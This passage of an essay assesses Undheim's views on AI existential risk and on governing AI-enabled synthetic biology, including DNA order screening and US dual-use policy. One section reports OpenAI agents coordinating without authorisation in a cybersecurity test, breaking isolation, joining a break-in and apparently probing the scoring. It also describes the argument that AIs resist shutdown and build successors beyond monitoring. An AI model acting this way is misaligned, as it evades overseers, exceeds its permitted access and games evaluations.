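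Undheim thinks developers should be answerable for the foreseeable end uses of their systems. This would give the people who know most about a system a reason to think about misuse before they release it. A 2024 EU directive goes some way towards this by treating software, including AI, as a product whose maker can be liable for harmful defects. But almost every use of a general-purpose chatbot is foreseeable. Somebody will use one to write fraudulent emails, just as somebody will use a kitchen knife in a robbery, and we don't usually sue the knife's maker. Under a workable law, liability would have to depend on what precautions the developer could reasonably have taken.

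Undheim wants models to be neither fully open nor fully closed. If a developer publishes a model, anyone can study and improve it, but anyone can also strip out its safeguards. If the developer keeps it closed, outsiders have to take the company's word about its dangers, and a few companies gain power that should worry anyone who fears colluding elites. There are options in between, such as giving outside researchers deep access to a model that the public can use only through a website. A company can open a closed model later, but it can't recall the copies of an open one, which is a reason to start cautiously.

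Finally, he recommends training for regulators. Several of his other proposals depend on it, since requiring developers to explain their AI systems doesn't help an official who can't follow the explanation. Training also helps protect against regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them.

### Who gains from the alarm?

Undheim reasonably suspected that some regulatory capture was happening in 2023. A large company can afford licences and audits that would ruin a small competitor, so it may gain from strict rules. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed to the US Senate that the government license the most powerful models. A month later Time magazine reported that OpenAI had been lobbying European officials to soften the AI Act. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

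But people with no AI products to protect from competition had raised the same concern. Brookings traces it to 2014, when the physicist Stephen Hawking voiced it together with leading AI researchers. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the 2023 statement, had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers. The political theorist Dan Zimmer, one of Undheim's colleagues at SERI, told CISAC that concern about AI as an existential risk first became prominent in the 1990s, among futurists and transhumanists (people who want to use technology to overcome human limits).

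A company can be right about a danger and still ask for rules that suit it. The charge of regulatory capture is therefore a good reason to read the proposed rules closely and ask who could afford to comply with them, but it is not evidence about whether an AI could escape control.

### The conversations on Futurized

Undheim has discussed these questions with people of very different views on his podcast, Futurized. It is mainly a business show, which he tells listeners will prepare them to "succeed and thrive no matter what happens", but it has also had an episode about human extinction.

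In the January 2024 Futurized episode *Émile P. Torres*, Undheim and the philosopher Émile Torres, who has written a history of the idea of human extinction, discussed whether we should put safeguarding the very long term ahead of today's problems. Torres is a prominent critic of people who put the long term first. At the 2023 Stanford conference, Torres had spoken about "agents of doom", people who deliberately seek mass death. One example, the historian Paul Edwards told CISAC, was Shoko Asahara, the leader of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, who hoped to provoke a nuclear war that only a faithful few would survive. Such people make Undheim's worry about human misuse of AI more credible, though unlike Asahara, the elites in his scenario want to rule the world rather than end it.

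Futurized's *Epistemic Security* (2024) is a conversation with Elizabeth Seger, a researcher at the London think tank Demos. "Epistemic security" is Seger's term for how well a society's ways of producing and sharing knowledge hold up under strain. It depends on whether people can get information, how safe the information environment is, and how sensitive people are to what they receive. Undheim told CISAC that strengthening it might deserve significant investment because it would help in any calamity.

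He and Seger also discussed whether companies should release the most advanced AI to the public. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 report led by Seger, argued that some future models may be too dangerous to publish openly and looked for other ways to get the benefits of openness. Its position is close to Undheim's middle position but puts more weight on how capable the model is.

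Zimmer was the guest in March 2024. Futurized's *Dan Zimmer* describes his research on how existential risk became a formal field of study in the early 2000s, in response to growing concern about machine superintelligence. He wants many more kinds of people to take part in the field. In the discussion published by CISAC, he warned that a small group of self-appointed specialists can easily mistake the end of their own way of life for the end of the world, and then demand sacrifices from everyone else. Undheim also wants more disciplines involved, but Zimmer's argument is more political because it concerns who gets to decide what is worth saving.

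According to Futurized's *Existential Risk Episodes*, the series continued until at least September 2024, when Undheim talked to the psychologist Dana Klisanin about coping with worry over existential risk.

### Is safety research too tied to today's algorithms?

Undheim made his main statements about the dangers of AI in 2023 and 2024. Since then he has written mostly about AI at work, including in *The Platinum Workforce*. Events since 2024 may have changed his mind, but they also allow a better test of what he said then.

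One of his complaints was that much technical safety work is too tied to current algorithms. He has a point about some of it. Researchers can read a model's reasoning only as long as models write it out before answering, and a method for interpreting one kind of neural network may not work on its successor. Other work would still be useful if the algorithms changed, because people can test whether a system helps with a cyberattack, restrict what it can reach, or keep records of what it does without knowing how it works inside.

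The complaint matters most if a change of algorithm is coming soon. Undheim and Ahmad assumed such a change in two of their combined scenarios, in which deep learning, the method behind current AI, needs too much energy and progress stalls. At the end of 2026, deep learning was still the basis of the leading systems, and they were still improving fast, so safety researchers who concentrated on it in 2023 were studying the right kind of system.

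### Does a runaway need human help?

Undheim's most important claim is that AI can escape control only if people collude with it. Alignment researchers would answer that it could do so without human help or any hostility towards humans. An AI with almost any goal has reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, because both help it reach the goal. Stuart Russell, who joined Hawking's warning in 2014, likes to say that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. A very capable system whose goal differs even slightly from what people want could come into conflict with them. Axios describes another route, in which an AI helps build better versions of itself faster than people can understand them, which makes them harder to monitor or contain.

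In 2023 this was mostly theory. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI agents had coordinated without authorisation during a cybersecurity test. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged messages, and many joined a break-in at another company. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

No human conspirator asked the agents to do this, so the incident is strong evidence against the idea that AI systems need human partners to act together against the wishes of the people in charge. It also resembles the process that alignment researchers describe, since the agents broke rules to get something useful for a task people had set. But it is not evidence that the agents wanted power or had plans beyond the test. It also wasn't a runaway, in which people can no longer regain control or reverse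 the effects.

Undheim could reply that people built the agents, gave them their tools and failed to contain them. That is true, and in his scenario AIs are "enabled by humans". But if building and running an AI counts as collusion, every AI disaster will involve collusion and his claim rules nothing out. Whether a runaway needs conspirators affects how AI should be regulated. If it does, governments should concentrate on catching them, but if carelessness is enough, developers also need to contain and monitor AI agents whose users are honest.

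The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two kinds of AI risk, which helps place Undheim in this debate. Decisive risk is the risk that an uncontrollable superintelligence takes over openly. Accumulative risk is the risk that smaller harms, such as security weaknesses and the erosion of political and economic institutions, build up and make society less resilient, until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

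Undheim's worry about embedded systems concerns accumulative risk. His scenario mixes gradual and abrupt risk, with decades of growing acceptance followed by an abrupt change around 2050. Kasirzadeh's account doesn't require a colluding elite, because companies under competitive pressure may hand over one decision after another to AI, each for a sensible reason. It therefore explains dependence on AI better than Undheim's scenario, which relies heavily on a conspiracy. But the two kinds of risk are compatible, because a society that had already put AI in charge of its banks and power stations would be easier for a hostile system to take over.

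### Can anyone stop AI?

Undheim also claims that no one can stop AI. He is right if he means that no one can erase the knowledge of how to build it. People have downloaded open models onto computers all over the world, and no government could find every copy. But training a model more powerful than any before it takes vast numbers of advanced chips, which very few companies can make. Governments could restrict the supply if they agreed to, so preventing the training of a more powerful model is easier than getting rid of one that people have already downloaded.

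In their own work, Undheim and Ahmad also assume that people can refuse a technology, since they conclude that society should reject innovations because of their harm to society when it identifies that harm early.

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next large model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. The delay shows that a leading developer can choose to slow down while its competitors carry on, which many people had thought commercial pressure would prevent. But Anthropic continued smaller-scale research and set the length of the delay itself. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The leading companies and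 their governments would have to attempt a longer stop together to find out whether one is possible.

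## How would he govern synthetic biology that uses AI?

Undheim's most detailed proposal for governing a technology concerns synthetic biology that uses AI, the combination that most worried his survey respondents. The proposal is about rules, institutions and who should be responsible for what. It contains little about extinction, unlike his scenarios for 2075.

Synthetic biologists design a change to an organism, build it, test it, and use the results to improve the next design. AI can speed up every step. In *The convergence of AI and synthetic biology* (2025), Groff-Vindman, Trump and colleagues described an automated system that improved production of lycopene, the red pigment in tomatoes, while testing fewer than 1 per cent of the possible variants. They expect similar methods to help with medicines, crops and pollution cleanup.

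AI makes synthetic biology more dangerous because it lets people with less training do work that used to require experts, and some of those people may be careless or malicious. Experts may also trust designs that neither they nor the AI can explain. Mistakes can be harder to correct than in most engineering because living things reproduce and spread.

Biologists call legitimate research "dual-use" if others could use its results to do harm. That covers much of biology, so the US government has a narrower category, "dual-use research of concern". This is research that can reasonably be expected to produce something others could directly misapply, with broad consequences for health, agriculture, the environment or national security. Whether a project falls into this category depends heavily on how reviewers interpret "reasonably" and "directly", which they have to do before anyone has done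 the experiment.

### The review and its four hypotheses

In *The whack-a-mole governance challenge for AI-enabled synthetic biology* (2024), Undheim looked for the best emerging practices for governing the field. He considered 653 abstracts and kept 204 sources, including 169 peer-reviewed papers. Of these papers, 81 discussed the impact of AI. The other 88 discussed risk but not explicitly from AI, which surprised him because several surveyed the latest tools. Only five papers, a popular article and an editorial discussed how generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, would affect synthetic biology. He submitted the review in December 2023, about a year after the release of ChatGPT, so journals had had little time to publish on the subject.

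He began with four hypotheses. One was that a literature on AI-enabled synthetic biology was just emerging. He found partial support for this, because the literature was young but contained little evidence on whether generative AI makes a big difference. Another was that industry could scale up biomanufacturing within a decade or so, even with proper safety checks. He found some support for this too, but scaling up depends on production methods and shared data standards that don't yet exist.

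Undheim found more support for the hypothesis that active stewardship is emerging as a best practice. Stewardship means governing through soft law, such as standards, guidelines and professional responsibility, instead of commands and bans. He concluded that top-down command is not enough and that the literature favours decentralised governance.

Undheim's boldest hypothesis was that most, if not all, AI development should immediately come under the rules for dual-use research of concern, and he reports "some support" for it. Taken literally, it would put translation apps under rules meant for dangerous biology. He remarks that in some ways all research is dual-use, but this counts against the hypothesis, because a category that includes everything doesn't help a review board decide what to examine. His more modest conclusion, that the American rules need updating for generative AI, is easier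 to accept. Those rules date back to a 2003 report, and he thinks the work of updating them should start at once, although the threat may not become clear for some years.

A literature review can show whether research on a topic exists, but it is much less able to show whether stewardship works or what the law should cover. Stewardship may fail to prevent accidents even if many papers recommend it. The review is also a narrow base for conclusions about governance, because only nine of its papers came from journals in the social sciences and humanities and another nine from management journals, compared with 114 from science, engineering and technology.

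The method was also loose. Undheim broadly followed the standard guidelines for systematic reviews, but he changed his search terms as he went and chose think tank and consultancy reports by his own judgement of their quality. He says that anyone repeating the search might get slightly different results, but that flexibility mattered more than exact repeatability in such a new field. That is reasonable for a first survey of a subject. But he was the only author, and careful systematic reviews usually have at least two people decide independently which papers to include, so that one person's preferences don't shape the sample.

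### Six levels, four types

The review's main product is a framework with six levels of governance and four types. Besides stewardship, there is the precautionary type, which relies on commands and hard law, bottom-up governance, which adapts to what the participants learn, and laissez-faire, which leaves matters to industry. Each level may favour one type, but Undheim insists that all four must be present at every level. These are some of his examples:

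| Level | Precautionary | Stewardship | Bottom-up | Laissez-faire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Certification of laboratories | Shared standards | A global observatory | Discussions among stakeholders |
| National | Dual-use rules | Research funding, monitoring | Regulatory flexibility | Deregulation, competition policy |
| Corporate | AI audits, screening of DNA orders | Company ethos | Safety checks during research | Self-governance, lobbying |
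| Laboratory | Approvals, spot checks | Professional certification | Periodic review | Product quality |
| Scientist | Safety programmes | Ethics, norms | Prizes | Self-regulation |
| Citizen | Information campaigns | Social acceptance | Participation in governance | Amateur biology |

Some of these fit badly. An information campaign is not a command, and lobbying is an attempt to influence governance rather than a form of it. Undheim seems to have included them to satisfy the rule that every type must appear at every level, when he could have left gaps. He never explains why a citizen needs a precautionary regime, or why a national government that regulates something well must also practise laissez-faire.

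Undheim compares the task to whack-a-mole, the arcade game in which a player hits plastic moles with a mallet as they pop up, usually a metaphor for futility. In his version, many players hold small rubber mallets, which represent laws, rules, norms and votes. The risk stays down only if they hit every level at the same time. He also cites the inventor's advice for scoring well, which is to look calmly at the middle of the board and keep the other moles in peripheral vision. Undheim wants those who govern synthetic biology to pay the same calm attention instead of reacting quickly to each new alarm.

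The advice is sensible, particularly for legislators, who tend to act just after a scandal. But Undheim asks for "minimum effective effort" and also says the framework needs an "all-of-society effort". Unlike a single decision-maker, thousands of officials, companies and scientists can't see the whole situation unless somebody tells them what the others are doing, and the framework doesn't give anyone that job.

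### An example: screening orders for DNA

Laboratories buy made-to-order DNA from specialist companies, and screening these orders shows how the six levels work together. When a company screens an order, it checks whether the DNA contains a sequence associated with a dangerous pathogen or toxin, and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it.

No global authority can require this, so global governance consists of shared standards and similar efforts in different countries. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, compares American policy with initiatives in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. She thinks screening may spread worldwide without a treaty if foreign suppliers have to screen to sell to Americans.

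On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a policy requiring anyone who receives federal money for life sciences to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. It replaces a 2024 framework that relied largely on suppliers' own assurances, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation that also works on biological threats.

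The companies do the screening. To qualify, they must use software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Some were already screening voluntarily. Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron, for example, states on its *sequence screening* page that it complies with the earlier framework and belongs to an industry group that develops a common screening procedure.

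The laboratory has to choose a certified supplier. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have good reason to watch what their staff buy. Scientists also have duties after the DNA arrives. Under guidance described in ASPR's *synthetic nucleic acid screening*, from the US health department's preparedness office, users who pass on sequences of concern should verify that the recipient is legitimate and record the transfer.

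Citizens have the smallest role, but they can influence the law. The policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers, and only Congress can extend it to them. Two bipartisan bills would require wider screening. HEAL Security reproduces an open letter in favour of such a law, and describes its supporters as ranging from the heads of the major AI companies to AI sceptics. The AI companies' support is welcome, but the law would require little of them, since DNA suppliers would have to do the screening.

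Going through the levels helps show who has been left out, such as the private buyer. But most of the protection comes from the supplier, and the government contributes mainly by making the supplier's work compulsory and checking it. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, call synthetic DNA an outstanding "chokepoint" for governance, meaning that control over a few companies affects everyone who depends on them. Where there is a chokepoint, a government does better to concentrate on that level than to divide its effort evenly among all six.

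But there isn't always a chokepoint. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, calls screening only one tool among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the new policy. Those measures would also help against natural pandemics, which fits Undheim's general preference for defences that work against several risks at once.

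### What the safety manuals leave out

Undheim noticed that neither of the two main manuals on laboratory safety mentioned precautions for AI. One is the American manual, which many other countries also follow, and the other is the World Health Organization's. Both editions date from 2020, before the current generation of AI.

He worries that AI will tempt laboratories to take on work that belongs in more secure ones. This would usually break the rules, but he points out that the rules are weak in some countries that are building new laboratories. He cites more than 88,000 accredited laboratories worldwide, but this figure greatly exaggerates the problem because many of them calibrate instruments or test building materials. The worry is still reasonable, since AI can give a team the knowledge for an experiment without the ventilation, training or supervision to do it safely. A revised manual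 could at least specify who must approve an experiment that an AI has designed.

### Is stewardship enough?

Undheim expected the state to lose its place as the main setter and enforcer of norms, but the opposite happened in the United States in 2026. Screening had been voluntary for most of its history, and according to the new policy's preamble, responsible suppliers had to compete with others that skipped the safeguards. Violators can now immediately lose federal funding and remain ineligible for up to five years.

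This supports Groff-Vindman and colleagues, who had argued a year earlier that self-policing fails against errors, malicious actors and harms that fall on other people. Undheim himself warned that soft law might delay or undermine hard law. Still, companies used the voluntary years to develop procedures that the government could later make compulsory, and major American suppliers have endorsed a law that would cover the whole market.

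Hard law has done less well with dual-use research. In July 2026 the White House announced a policy on dangerous research with pathogens. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), it covers all pathogens instead of a fixed list, bans federal funding for seven kinds of experiment, and replaces the funding agencies' own reviews with an independent board. Researchers must identify possible dangers before they apply for money. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, said the policy could prove either too loose or too strict. Gronvall thought it would frighten people away from infectious disease research altogether. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the vague wording will complicate the rules.

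Undheim had warned that "imperfect, imprecise and rapidly outdated laws" would limit research in undesirable ways, and here he seems to have been right. An inspector can check whether a company screened an order, but deciding whether an experiment might one day cause serious harm takes judgement, and a ban doesn't make that judgement easier. Command-and-control therefore suits screening better than the oversight of research, which still has to rely heavily on professional responsibility. It is too early to know how well either policy performs, since the screening rules don't take full effect until October 2027.

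### Safeguards in the AI itself

Undheim thought it might be necessary to build safeguards into AI systems and even limit access to biological design tools. AI companies have since done some of this. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against the model helping people with biological and other weapons, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Two months later OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent. Google DeepMind has developed SynthID Bio, which puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins without spoiling their function. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* presents SynthID Bio as a way for DNA suppliers to be more confident about what they ship, though the tool is still a proof of concept.

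These measures are mostly self-governance, since each company decides when its own model is dangerous enough to need them. Undheim's framework gives little help in deciding whether that is acceptable. It puts all companies on one level, and its example of good corporate practice is AstraZeneca, a drug company that audits the AI it uses. The developer of a general-purpose model differs from AstraZeneca because its decisions affect millions of users.

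Groff-Vindman and colleagues are more specific about where to intervene. They want human experts to approve an AI's work at critical points, such as before an automated laboratory builds what the AI has designed, and they accept that this will slow innovation. They also admit that people who rely on algorithms may lose the skill to criticise them. Experts who approve designs they don't understand would delay the work without making it much safer, so human approval works only if laboratories keep training people to do what the machines now do.

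### Who goes first, who pays, and how would anyone know?

Undheim doesn't say which level should act first. He wants all of them to act at once, but in practice somebody has to start. In American screening, the industry acted first, followed by the federal government. He also doesn't say who should pay, and even a detailed policy can fail for lack of money. NIST has to write the standards, test the software and maintain the list of sequences, but only "subject to the availability of funding". 王 reports that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, isn't sure the money will come, although he calls the move to verified screening real progress.

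Undheim also offers no measure of success for the framework as a whole. He lists a few indicators for laboratories, such as how often engineered organisms escape, but a government couldn't use them to judge whether its mixture of the four types was working. Monrad and colleagues show what such a measure could look like. By 2030 they want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests, while legitimate customers can still get DNA cheaply and easily. The percentages are debatable, but it will be possible to check whether suppliers have reached them.

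*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) divides the work by task rather than by level. The tasks run from preventing and detecting an attack to finding out who was responsible and recovering afterwards. This makes it easier to notice a task that nobody is doing, whereas Undheim's levels are better for noticing who has no role. *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology* (2026) sets out a repeating cycle of identifying, assessing and addressing risks. It combines a literature review with a Delphi process, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the others' answers. This process gives some protection against the blind spots of a single author, although experts can agree and still be wrong.

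Undheim answers demands for more detail by saying that best practices will change so fast that we may chase them in vain. He is right that nobody should write today's screening software into law, and Groff-Vindman and colleagues agree that regulation must adapt as evidence comes in. But rapid change is a reason to revise rules often, not to leave out who is responsible for them. The American screening policy calls for a review at least every four years, and NTI wants Congress to require one every two. A government can therefore decide now who acts and who pays, and revise those decisions as the technology changes.
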